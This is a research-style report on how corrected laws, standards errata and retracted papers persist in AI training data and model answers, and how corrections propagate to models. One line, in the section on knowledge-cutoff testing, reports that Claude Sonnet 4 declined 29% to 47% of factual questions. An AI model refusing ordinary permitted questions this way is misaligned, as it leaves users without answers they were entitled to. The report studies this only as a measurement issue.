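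The first search rule failed its check, with 24 of 30 cases correct. Gracia then made the rule stricter by requiring longer passages, and all 30 cases in a new sample were correct. The 95.5% figure depends on this revised rule, but it is plausible because EurlexResources contains acts as the EU first published them, and Gracia found no corrigendum among 337,204 documents. The result therefore probably reflects one decision about what to collect rather than thousands of separate oversights.

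Many of the corrections are minor. In a random sample of 100, Claude classified 46 as serious because they changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or what a rule covers. At that rate, the whole dataset would contain about 900 serious errors. For example, the French version of a directive on road transport workers required records of working time to be kept for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two. Changes to what a rule covers make up 26 of the 46, and Gracia calls this the most debatable class. Of the 46 errors, 21 are in acts that were still in force in October 2026.

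### Copies on other websites

Gracia searched the 599 million French and Italian pages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, for the same kind of error. Of 1,764 errors, 124 (7.0%) appeared there, or about 116 after a further check. These counts are minimums because Claude read no more than five pages per error. For 113 of the 124 errors, the confirmed copy was on a website that the EU doesn't run.

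Gracia searched a sample of 147.6 million pages from the English FineWeb corpus for known errors in internet standards. The sample contained the wrong wording for 60 of 2,321 verified errata (2.6%), including the sentence from RFC 3390. The RFC Editor lists 38 of the 60 as technical errors rather than editorial ones such as typos. The sample contained the corrected wording for only two of the 60. The full English corpus is about 150 times as large as the sample, so it probably contains many more of the errors.

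This result depends heavily on which date counts as the correction. Gracia included pages crawled more than a month after somebody reported the error, but confirmation can take longer. For RFC 3390, it took three months. Only two of the 60 errors remain under a stricter rule, which starts from the last update to the erratum's record. Gracia attributes most of this drop to a 2019 database migration that gave many old errata a new update date. If that is right, the stricter rule excludes many pages that were crawled after the correction.

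### Retracted papers

Gracia also compared 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 with peS2o, the scientific part of an open training corpus called Dolma. About 12,200 of the papers, nearly one in three, were in peS2o. Among papers in health and biology, the share was 48%. The first check of the matching failed, with 25 of 30 matches correct. A larger check found 145 of 150 correct, and Gracia reduced the count to allow for the false matches.

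For 115 of those 145 papers (79%), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. If the same share holds for the rest, training on peS2o would expose a model to about 9,700 retracted papers with no sign that they had been retracted.

NISO recommends putting "RETRACTED:" in the titles of retracted papers, so that the label can also appear in the reference lists of papers that cite them. This is little help in peS2o, where only three of the 3,001 papers that Gracia examined still had a reference list.

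Because of this, Gracia had to use OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, to find out whether later papers cite the retracted ones. In a random sample of 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier, 212 (53%) were cited a year or more after their retraction. The median was one late citation per paper, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations. OpenAlex marks 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so authors citing them could have found the warning there.

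Claude then read some of the citing papers and confirmed 24 citations. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results. This step also failed its check, mainly because publishers' websites blocked access, so these citations are only examples. They are consistent with the much larger citation studies, which found that few authors acknowledge a retraction.

### What five models answered

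The audit also tested whether models answer with the uncorrected version. Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious EU corrections, each with a different answer in the original and the corrected text. Five models answered them without access to any documents: three from Mistral, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Gracia chose models that could run locally or through a French hosting company, which excluded the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

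In 168 of the 295 answers, the model gave neither version, though only one answer included an admission of not knowing. Of the 127 answers that gave a version, 57 (45%) gave the wrong one. This error rate was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for other corrections. For example, on a rule about plastics that touch food, all five models answered that a certain test was optional, as in the original text, but the corrected text makes it mandatory.

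With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 60%, which includes the 50% that a model would get by guessing between the two versions. Gracia didn't ask about passages that had never needed a correction, so it isn't clear how well these models know EU law in general.

In a second test, the same models saw both versions of each passage and had to pick the one that applies. Gracia asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time:

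- With no further information, the models chose the corrected version in 53.4% of cases.
- When Gracia added the name of the act and the location of the passage, the result was the same, 53.4%.
- When Gracia also labelled the passages "original text" and "corrigendum", each with its date, it rose to 92.9%.

Without labels, the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. A model that always does this scores 50%, because the corrected passage comes second half the time. With labels, these four models were right in 99% to 100% of cases, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right in only 65%. Gracia acknowledges that the labels made the task easy, but the test still shows that the larger models can use a text's status when it is labeled, and that they couldn't work it out from the wording.

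Gracia tried to test whether errors in datasets like EurlexResources caused the models' wrong answers by comparing two versions of a model trained to fill in hidden words. One version had received extra training on MultiLegalPile, which includes EurlexResources, and the other had not. Gracia predicted that the version with extra training would favour the wrong wording at least five percentage points more often. Over 1,602 pairs of passages, it favoured the wrong wording in 53.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the other version, and the difference could be due to chance.

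The audit therefore doesn't show that the errors in these datasets caused the wrong answers. The null result doesn't rule this out for the five chat models, which are of a different type and learned from other data. These models may also have learned some right answers from text in other languages, since a directive that needed correcting only in French was presumably right in English from the beginning.

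Models do no better at recognising retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. They wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases, and when they correctly answered yes, their reasons were often wrong. In the same kind of test on 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, Thelwall counted only 28 false claims of retraction.

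### Why quality filters don't catch these errors

Quality filters don't solve the problem, because they score how a page is written and don't check its facts. RFC 3390 would get practically the same score whether it said "larger" or "smaller".

Running a large language model on every page of a web crawl would cost too much, so dataset builders have one grade a sample of pages and then train a much smaller model, called a classifier, to imitate those grades. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three such classifiers. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same, and the study compared the classifiers' scores before and after.

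All three classifiers scored the rewritten pages higher. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which selects the educational subset of FineWeb, rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Roughly 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, would have changed from rejected to accepted. These figures are approximate because the model may have changed some facts while rewriting, but the scores evidently depend partly on style.

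The large models that supply the grades are part of the problem. When people graded 100 of the pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. The classifiers can also process only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so a correction notice at the end of a long article may not affect its score.

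Even meaningless text can pass the filters used to build training datasets. Some website owners generate endless pages of nonsense to waste the time of AI crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran such pages through the filters behind three web corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. The filters removed some kinds of nonsense and kept others, depending on the page's format. None of them checked whether the content was correct. The researchers also scanned two monthly crawls in the released FineWeb corpus, over 443 million documents in total, and found one page of nonsense from a known source.

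A single page will hardly affect a model, but a filter that can pass meaningless text can't be expected to catch a wrong retention period in a well-written directive. Zhang and colleagues recommend that builders verify factual claims or use information from outside the text to identify suspect sources. Such information already exists for errors that have been officially corrected.

### Journal archives under licence

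Publishers also sell AI companies access to their archives for use as training data. In 2024, Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, agreed to give Microsoft access to content from nearly 3,000 journals to train AI models.

Such a deal can unintentionally include retracted papers, because they usually stay in the publisher's archive. If the publisher delivers the whole archive, it delivers them too, unless the deal excludes them.

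Journals will retract some of the papers only after the publisher has delivered them, so the buyer needs regular updates to learn of the retractions. The *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker*, run by the research and advisory organisation Ithaka S+R, notes that no standard terms have emerged and lists the handling of corrections and retractions among the open questions. No one seems to have published a count of the retracted papers in any licensed archive.

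Publishers know about this gap. In May 2025, NISO held two workshops with about two dozen leaders from publishers and their suppliers. Participants named the lack of version tracking as a risk and recommended retraction alerts and standard procedures for refreshing data, NISO's director reported in *We Need AI Standards for Scholarly Publishing* (Carpenter, 2025).

A newer type of licence could make updates easier. In October 2026, six publishers, including Sage and BMJ Group, agreed to share more than 20 million papers with Redpine, a Swedish company that gives AI firms access to non-public material. Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) reports that Redpine will pay the publishers and authors for each use. If an AI agent looks up a paper each time it needs it, a retraction can take effect as soon as Redpine updates its copy, whereas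 a model trained on a delivered archive would have to be retrained first.

### Drop, replace or flag

A dataset builder who knows a text has been corrected can drop it, replace it, or keep it and flag it. Gracia suggests these remedies and points to public registers that support them. The best choice depends on the type of correction.

Dropping papers from a dataset suits retractions. Retractions are registered in the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref, the organisation that registers DOIs for publishers, bought in 2023 and made public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, anyone can download the database as a file that Retraction Watch updates every working day. The file gives the date of each retraction, the reasons for it and the paper's DOI, so a dataset builder can find and remove the listed papers by matching DOIs. Crossref says Retraction Watch checks each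 entry by hand before adding it.

Removing retracted papers also removes some sound research. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, the notices cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A dataset builder could use the listed reasons to keep some of these papers, though a notice may give several reasons. A model also can't learn from a removed paper that its finding was withdrawn, while later papers that repeat the finding stay in the corpus. Removing a whole document makes little sense for an erratum like the one for RFC 3390, which concerns a single word.

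Replacing the wrong passage works better there. *Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports* (Russo and Mahoney, 2026) describes a database with separate fields for the original and corrected text, which anyone can download as a single file. A program can search for the original text and replace it with the corrected text. It must use only verified entries, because the file also includes rejected and unreviewed reports. For EU law, the website EUR-Lex offers consolidated versions of acts with the corrections included, so a dataset builder can replace the whole document.

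Replacing the faulty text with a corrected version takes the most work and can introduce new mistakes. For example, an erratum to another standard, RFC 1534, changes an option number from 51 to 53, and a program that changed every 51 in the document could damage correct text. Some RFC errata exist only as free-text notes, which a program can't simply insert. A consolidated EU act also includes later amendments, so it may differ from the original by much more than the correction. Most retractions include no corrected text.

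**Flagging** preserves the most information. The builder keeps the text and adds a field with its status, the date and a link to the notice. Each user of the dataset can then decide what to leave out, and someone studying scientific fraud can still find the retracted papers. Flags also help with retrieval, since the larger models in Gracia's test nearly always chose the right passage when given the labels.

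A flag works only if every later user preserves it and acts on it. In *Retraction without Traction*, Stade and Williams found that OpenAIRE, an EU-backed database of research that other tools build on, has no field for retractions, although Crossref already supplies the information. A flag in a separate field doesn't reach the model during training unless the builder also writes it into the text. Gracia tested labels only in prompts, so the audit doesn't show whether a label in the training text would work.

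Whichever option builders choose, they have to repeat the comparison for each new version of the dataset, because the registers keep growing. The comparison is much easier for collections of papers, standards or laws, where each document has an identifier, than for copies on ordinary websites. To find those copies, a builder has to search for the wrong wording, as Gracia did, and then check that each match really repeats the error.

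## How long does a correction take to reach a model, and what does the error do meanwhile?

At best, a corrected web page reaches a newly released model in about three to six months. It usually takes far longer, because people are slow to notice errors, many copies stay uncorrected, and training datasets keep old versions of a page for years. Meanwhile, models can repeat the error in new pages, which later models also learn from.

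### Eight stages of delay

A correction passes through up to eight stages before it reaches a model's users. The figures below come from different kinds of text, so adding them would not give a typical total.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices the error | over 13 years for the wrong word in the internet standard RFC 3390 |
| The publisher corrects the source | three months for the same word, from report to confirmation |
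| Others correct texts that copied or cited it | median of 1,344 days for Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers |
| A crawler collects the corrected page | about a month between crawls, longer if the crawler skips the page |
| A builder releases a new dataset | no typical figure |
| A company trains a model on it | about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model |
| The company releases the model | two to five months after the newest data, for several 2026 models |
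| Users move to the new model | GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until 28 months after its newest data |

The time it takes to notice an error varies most. Wikipedia's patrollers flag most hoaxes within an hour, and notes on X typically appear about 15 hours after the post. Nobody seems to have measured the delay for copies on ordinary websites, such as the five copies of the invented drug page, or published figures on how often Common Crawl's crawler returns to a particular page.

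Datasets can be much older than the models that use them. C4, a widely used corpus, comes from a single crawl in April 2019. Cheng and colleagues list it among the training data of OLMo, a model from 2024. If a website corrected one of the crawled pages in May 2019, C4 still contains the uncorrected version, and models trained on C4 learn from that version.

### From the newest data to the release

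A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data runs up to. The dates below for Anthropic's models come from its pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026) gives its release date. The release dates for Google's models are the dates of their model cards (the documents that describe each model), as given in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

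| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap from the end of the cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February 2026 | about 12 months |

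The gap between a model's cutoff and its release includes training time, so training time shouldn't be added to it. The gap used to be longer at OpenAI. GPT-4o came out about seven months after its cutoff. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a cutoff of September 2024 according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a gap of about ten months.

A correction can miss a model's training cutoff even if it comes soon after the error. The first health website published its wrong dose in June 2026 and corrected it at the end of July, after the cutoff of every model in the table. Fable 5.1 could have learned the error but not the correction. A newer model may not have learned the correction either, because companies can release several models with the same cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

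A correction can be in the newest model while many people still use an older one that learned the error. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 28 months after its cutoff of October 2023. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5 available until at least June 2027, about 16 months after its cutoff. Developers who build products on a model need this stability, and OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, according to *OpenAI models*.

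### What a single cutoff date leaves out

A cutoff gives the date of the newest training data, but a model may have learned little from the months or years just before it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* warns that the model's knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025, 14 months before the stated cutoff. A correction in one of those domains would have had to appear about 19 months before the model's release to reach it. Anthropic publishes two dates for some models. Its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that Claude Haiku 4.5 learned from data up to July 2025, but that the company considers the model's knowledge reliable only to February 2025.

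Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested such dates in *LLMLagBench* by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and they used a statistical method to look for dates after which the average score dropped.

Grok 4 scored high until November 2024, its developer's stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and then to 0.05 after December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. OpenAI gave July 2024 as the cutoff for its open model gpt-oss-120b, but the model's score had already dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 after September 2023.

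Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops like Sonnet 4's may come from a later stage of training on a smaller amount of newer text. The questions may also contribute. At least eleven models from nine companies had their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine had a break in their data then. Refusals also complicate the result, since Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions before its first drop and 47% between the two drops. The late drops are better evidence because they differ between models and often match the stated cutoffs.

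### Why old versions outnumber new ones

*Dated Data* (2024) examined which version of a changed page a model has learned, which a test on news events can't show. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents predated 2023. They dated each document by finding the monthly version of the same article that needed the fewest changes to match it.

New crawls contain a lot of old text. A crawl from 2023 included versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, partly because other websites had copied the articles and never updated them. Leaving out Wikipedia's own site doesn't solve this. The RefinedWeb corpus excludes all pages from wikipedia.org, but a model trained only on it was still best at predicting Wikipedia articles as they read around January 2020.

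Duplicate filters also miss many copies. Besides the copies that differed only in spacing, Cheng and colleagues found some that differed only in footnote numbers, and RedPajama even contained some documents twice, word for word.

How far a model lags behind its newest training data depends on whether the text changes after publication. The researchers treated New York Times articles as fixed once published, and models predicted these articles less well from early 2020 on, when the models' web data ended. For Wikipedia pages, which are edited over time, several models matched versions that were years older than their newest data. The Wikipedia result is the relevant one for corrections, because they are also edits to existing pages.

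Deliberate repetition can counteract this, as it did in the Pile, which included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies, the best match moved to an earlier date and became less sharp because older versions from web crawls remained in the data.

There seems to be no later count of this kind for a corpus from 2025 or 2026. A related study, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), found that the year models associate with the present tense matches their training data cutoff well. But a model can get the year roughly right and still repeat a number from an old page.

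### How long old copies stay in the majority

Suppose a page is wrong for 44 monthly crawls, about as long as the median delay for Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers. Somebody then fixes it, the crawler collects it every month, and a dataset builder keeps every capture. After *k* more crawls, the share of wrong copies is

44 ÷ (44 + *k*)

After the first corrected crawl, 98% of the copies are still wrong. That share falls to half after 44 more crawls, or nearly four years, and to a tenth after 396 crawls, or 33 years. The longer an error has been online, the longer the corrected version takes to outnumber it.

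If the builder keeps only the newest version from each address, the share of copies with the error falls from 100% to zero with the first crawl that captures the correction. If the crawler visits the page only every fourth month on average, this takes about four monthly crawls.

However, keeping only the newest version removes old captures of the corrected page, and somebody still has to find and correct the copies on other sites. If five other sites copied the page at the beginning and never fix it, five of the six newest versions are still wrong. With every capture kept, the wrong share slowly approaches the same five sixths.

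Removing duplicates across months can discard the corrected page and keep the old one. For this reason, *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) by default removed duplicates only within each of its 114 monthly Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024, which leaves old versions from earlier months in the data.

### Updating a model instead of retraining it

Li and colleagues tested whether developers could update a model every month instead of training a new one from scratch. They trained models with 3 billion weights on successive months of web text and compared them with a series retrained from scratch about every two years. With the right settings, the updated models predicted held-out web text nearly as well as the retrained ones, which took 2.6 times as much computing in total.

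The updates worked well only with replay, which means mixing data from earlier months into each update. Without it, the models got much worse at predicting older web pages. In one version, half of the data in each update came from the current month and the rest was split equally among all earlier months.

Replay means that the model trains on the uncorrected page again. In the 44-crawl example, the corrected version would get half the weight in the first update after the fix, far more than the 2% it would get if all 45 captures counted equally. The wrong versions would get the other half, and their share would fall to about 25% by the 44th update. These are shares of the training data in each update, and the study didn't test which version of a corrected fact the model would then give.

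The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a software library that changes slowly, but hurt on programming questions and on PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. Corrected pages are probably more like PyTorch, since the old text is no use once somebody has replaced it.

### When models learn from earlier models

A model that has learned an error may write new pages containing it, and those pages can end up in the next model's training data along with the corrected page and the old copies.

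In early research on such loops in 2023 and 2024, Shumailov and colleagues studied models that each learned from the previous model's output. The output became increasingly distorted and less varied, which they called model collapse. Each model learns from a limited sample, so rare things can be missing from it, and later models have no other source to learn them from. Other researchers then found that keeping all the original data could prevent collapse, at least in simple models.

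The web is different from both situations, because people keep adding new text while models add theirs. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analysed this case mathematically. In each round, a model learns from everything collected so far, plus some new real data and some output from the previous model. They proved that under fairly general conditions, the distance between the model's output and the real data shrinks at least in proportion to

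*t* to the power of −min(*p*, *r*)

*t* is the number of rounds, *r* is the share of real data in each round's new data, and *p* describes how fast the same method would learn from clean data. If *p* and *r* are equal, progress is slightly slower. With *p* = 0.5, the guaranteed distance after 100 rounds would be about 10% of its starting value if 70% of the new data were real, and about 63% if only 10% were real, ignoring constant factors. The model keeps improving in both cases, but much more slowly when most of the new data comes from models.

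Wang and colleagues also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real text, its output became repetitive and it got steadily worse at predicting real articles, but it kept improving when each round included 10% real text. They measured variety and prediction but didn't check facts.

Their most important result for corrections concerns real data that is itself wrong. If the real data has a constant bias, the models converge to that bias. If the bias shrinks over time, the models can still approach the truth, but the guaranteed rate is no faster than the rate at which the bias shrinks. So a supply of human-written text prevents collapse, but it doesn't remove an error that people keep repeating.

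### When an early error can become permanent

A less reassuring result comes from Google Research, in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026). They studied a program that sorts examples into two classes. In each round, it receives new examples, some labeled correctly and the rest labeled by the previous model, with no way to distinguish them. It then retrains in the ordinary way, choosing the rule that best fits all the data so far.

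They proved that this method can get stuck on an early error if more than half of the new labels come from models. Suppose the drug in the example is so rare that the first model's training data doesn't mention it, and the model guesses 50 mg. From then on, every new AI-written page gives 50 mg, every human-written page gives 5 mg, and each new model repeats the more common dose.

The wrong pages' lead then follows a random walk, rising by one with each AI-written page and falling by one with each human-written page. If at most half of the new pages are AI-written, the correct pages will eventually catch up. If 60% are AI-written, there is a 20% chance that the wrong pages take the lead at once and never lose it. At 90%, the chance is 80%. Above half, the chance is twice the AI-written share minus one. Because the error concerns one rare case, it would hardly change overall accuracy, and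 an average test score might not reveal it.

The two papers seem to disagree, because Wang and colleagues found continued improvement with any constant share of real data. This is probably because their models treat minority views differently. Wang and colleagues assume a model that reproduces the proportions in its data, so if 30% of the pages give 5 mg, about 30% of its output does too. The model in the other paper's example gives only the majority answer. A chatbot that usually gives its most probable answer may behave more like that model.

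Amin and colleagues also proved that other training methods would eventually learn the truth as long as some of the new labels are real. One of them relies on labels that differ from what the previous model would have given. Such a label can't have come from that model, so it must be correct. Labels that agree with the model are less informative, because the model may have produced them.

That reasoning depends on assumptions that don't hold on the web. People also make mistakes, so a page that disagrees with the last model may simply be wrong. AI-written pages come from many companies' models, and developers don't know exactly what share of the data is AI-written. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't directly cover the measure of error that developers normally use to train language models. Neither paper includes the filtering and later training that real models go through.

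### A simple model of the error share

A simple calculation shows how the amount of AI-written text and the number of corrections work together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each new model learns from the latest round of web text, and let

- *e* be the share of statements that are wrong in the current round,
- *a* be the share of the next round's text that AI writes,
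- *h* be the share of statements that people get wrong,
- *n* be the share of new errors that a model adds to those it has learned,
- *c* be the share of errors that people correct before the next model is trained.

The share of wrong statements in the next round is then

*e′* = (1 − *c*) × [(1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × (*e* + *n*)]

With *h* and *n* at 2% and *c* at 10%, the error share settles at about 2.6% if AI writes 35% of the text, roughly its share of recently published pages in Pew Research Center's sample. If AI writes 90%, an error share that starts at 2% reaches 3.4% after one round and 8.6% after ten, and eventually settles at about 9.5%.

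The results differ because errors last longer when AI writes more of the text. In each round, people and models make new errors in 2% of statements, and 1.8% remain after corrections. When AI writes 35% of the text, it repeats about a third of the remaining errors in the next round, so they soon disappear. When it writes 90%, it repeats 81% of them, and an average error lasts more than five rounds.

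Correcting 50% of errors instead of 10% therefore leaves fewer new errors and makes the old ones disappear faster. With 50% corrected, the error share settles at about 1.8% even when 90% of the text is AI-written, which is lower than in the example with far less AI text and few corrections.

Only corrections made before the next model is trained count toward *c*. If companies halve the time between models, people have half as long to correct each round's errors.

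The calculation leaves out a lot:

- It treats all errors as equally easy to correct. In reality, people soon fix some errors and never find others.
- It uses the same correction rate for human-written and AI-written text, although AI-written pages often have nobody responsible for them.
- It replaces all the text in every round. Real datasets keep old captures, which makes corrections slower to take effect.
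- It assumes that a model repeats errors as often as they occur in its training text. A model that has read the right dose on most pages may ignore a few wrong ones, or it may repeat a common error even more often than its sources do.
- It keeps *n* constant, though newer models may make fewer new errors.

It also leaves out retrieval, which can give a model the corrected page as soon as a search engine has collected it.

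### What if AI-written pages fill the search results?

Retrieval avoids the wait for a new model only if the search finds the corrected page. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how AI-written pages affect search results. They took 1,000 questions from a standard test set and collected ten web pages for each from Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then combined each question's pages into 20 new articles written to rank well in searches.

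The researchers added one of these articles per question in each of 20 rounds, until 67% of the documents were AI-written. By then, AI-written articles made up about 80% of the top ten results, both with BM25, a traditional method that ranks documents by matching words, and with a language model that ranked them by meaning. Between 82% and 87% of the answering model's citations were to AI-written articles.

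In this experiment, the takeover of the results, which Yu and colleagues call "retrieval collapse", sharply narrowed the range of sources but hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. With BM25, the share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 67.7%, and with the language model as ranker it rose from 68.4% to 70.2%. One reason is that the AI-written articles were better sources for these questions. Another model judged that 67% of them contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the original pages.

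In a second test, the researchers had the model write articles with plausible but wrong names and numbers. When these articles were 67% of the documents, they made up 19% of BM25's top ten results. The language-model ranker kept almost all of them out of its top ten. The answering model rarely cited them with either ranker, and accuracy with BM25 fell only to 65.6%.

Neither test included a correction. The AI-written articles in the first test were rewrites of the original pages as they stood on one day. These rewrites, which held most of the top places, would have kept any error that the owner of an original page later fixed.

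## What does a model do with an error and its correction, and can it be repaired after training?

A model that trains on a correction usually starts giving the new answer, but it may still answer "yes" when asked whether the old one is true. Developers can edit the model's weights or train it further, though both can damage other information stored in the model. The quickest repair is retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model the corrected text along with the question. Retrieval can fail if the search also finds the outdated text, or if the search system has no record that a journal retracted a paper.

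### Why a new claim doesn't delete an old one

Pretraining rewards a model only for giving a high probability to whatever comes next in the text. Suppose a model reads the six copies of the invented drug page, five with 50 mg and one with 5 mg, and nothing else about the drug. If it gives 50 mg the probability *p* and 5 mg the rest, its average penalty over the six pages, called the loss, is

−(5/6) × log *p* − (1/6) × log(1 − *p*)

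This is smallest when *p* is 5/6, so the best prediction matches the proportions in the data. One more page with 5 mg would lower *p* to 5/7, but the formula doesn't let one page cancel another.

A page that reads "the dose is 5 mg, not 50 mg" is also just text for the model to predict. The model may learn from it to treat the other five pages as less reliable, but the training objective doesn't require that.

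Models often prefer the correct answer when their training data contains contradictory ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that this is because training favours predictable text. Correct solutions to mathematics problems all follow the same rules, which makes them easier to predict than random mistakes. This advantage disappears if the errors are consistent with each other. The effect probably helps little with an error in a drug dose, because the rest of the page doesn't determine whether the dose should be 5 mg or 50 mg.

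Models may also learn to estimate how reliable a text is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows that doing so improves a model's predictions if true statements tend to appear near other true statements. This could protect a model from a website full of errors, but it may not protect it from the wrong dose on the drug page if the rest of the page is correct.

### Accepting both the old answer and the new one

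In *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre reported what happens when a fact changes during training. They invented 150 facts that no model could already know, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote each fact as ten differently worded sentences and trained eight open models from four families on them. Once a model had learned a fact, they replaced the answer in all ten sentences and continued training.

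The models switched to the new answer and almost never gave the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the training sentences, which never stated that the old answer was wrong. Real updates often leave this out too, because a corrected web page usually gives the new number without mentioning the old one.

The dose a model gives a user can therefore depend on how the question is worded. A model might answer "5 mg" when asked for the daily dose, but "yes" when asked whether the dose is 50 mg. A developer who asked only the first question would conclude that the correction had worked.

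Another of their experiments suggests that the old answer could last a long time. After the models had learned the invented facts, the researchers trained them on unrelated ones. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. A model might therefore still confirm an error long after it has stopped stating it unprompted.

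To look for the same pattern in commercial models, they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a certain song had held a certain position in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly US singles chart, in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This is weaker evidence, because the wrong song really had held the position in another week, and the models may have confused the dates.

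### Right answers, wrong decisions

A model can also recall a corrected fact but fail to use it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then used the models' answers in a guessing game.

Each game has a board with eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. A simple program then picks the city that best fits the answers, and a single wrong answer doesn't change its pick.

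The researchers then trained the models on the true capitals. On direct questions, the repair looked almost complete, with the models preferring the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But in the game, their answers led to the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

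The corrected models' answers had become almost random. They answered yes to 50.1% of the questions where yes was right and to 49.0% of those where it was wrong. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which won only 25 of 825 games. Learning the falsehood and then the correction had apparently damaged their ability to use the fact, although they could still recall it.

This result comes from three runs of a single model, in which false statements replaced the true ones in the training data. On the web, an error usually appears alongside correct statements. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on such a mixture, correction did much less harm. Accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the corrected models were sometimes better and sometimes worse than models never trained on the false statements.

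They also studied a real falsehood from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, the claim in Facebook posts that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them with lighting fires on purpose. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions of the posts.

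Only 7 of those 15 false accounts gave the number 183. The other 8 gave a different number, such as 13 or 133, so a developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed them. People in Johnson and Seifert's warehouse experiment similarly kept mentioning the paint and gas after reading that the closet had been empty.

### What models know about retractions

A retracted paper is a particularly hard case because the paper and its retraction notice are usually separate texts. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them and corrected or questioned many of the others. The model assessed the quality of each paper's research 30 times, based on the title and abstract. None of the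 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

Nobody had asked the model about retractions, so it might have had information about some that it didn't mention. In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive, including some about at least one claim that other researchers had disproved over a decade earlier. Some of the other claims may be true despite the retraction, though Thelwall's team had excluded papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

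In a 2026 test, Thelwall asked the three open models directly about retraction, and they still missed most of the well-known cases. All three identified the same 14 of the 161 papers, when independent guesses would be expected to produce fewer than one such overlap, and all three missed the same 125. The models had evidently learned about a few retractions in training. For the rest, they often answered that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, as if they had only searched the text they were given.

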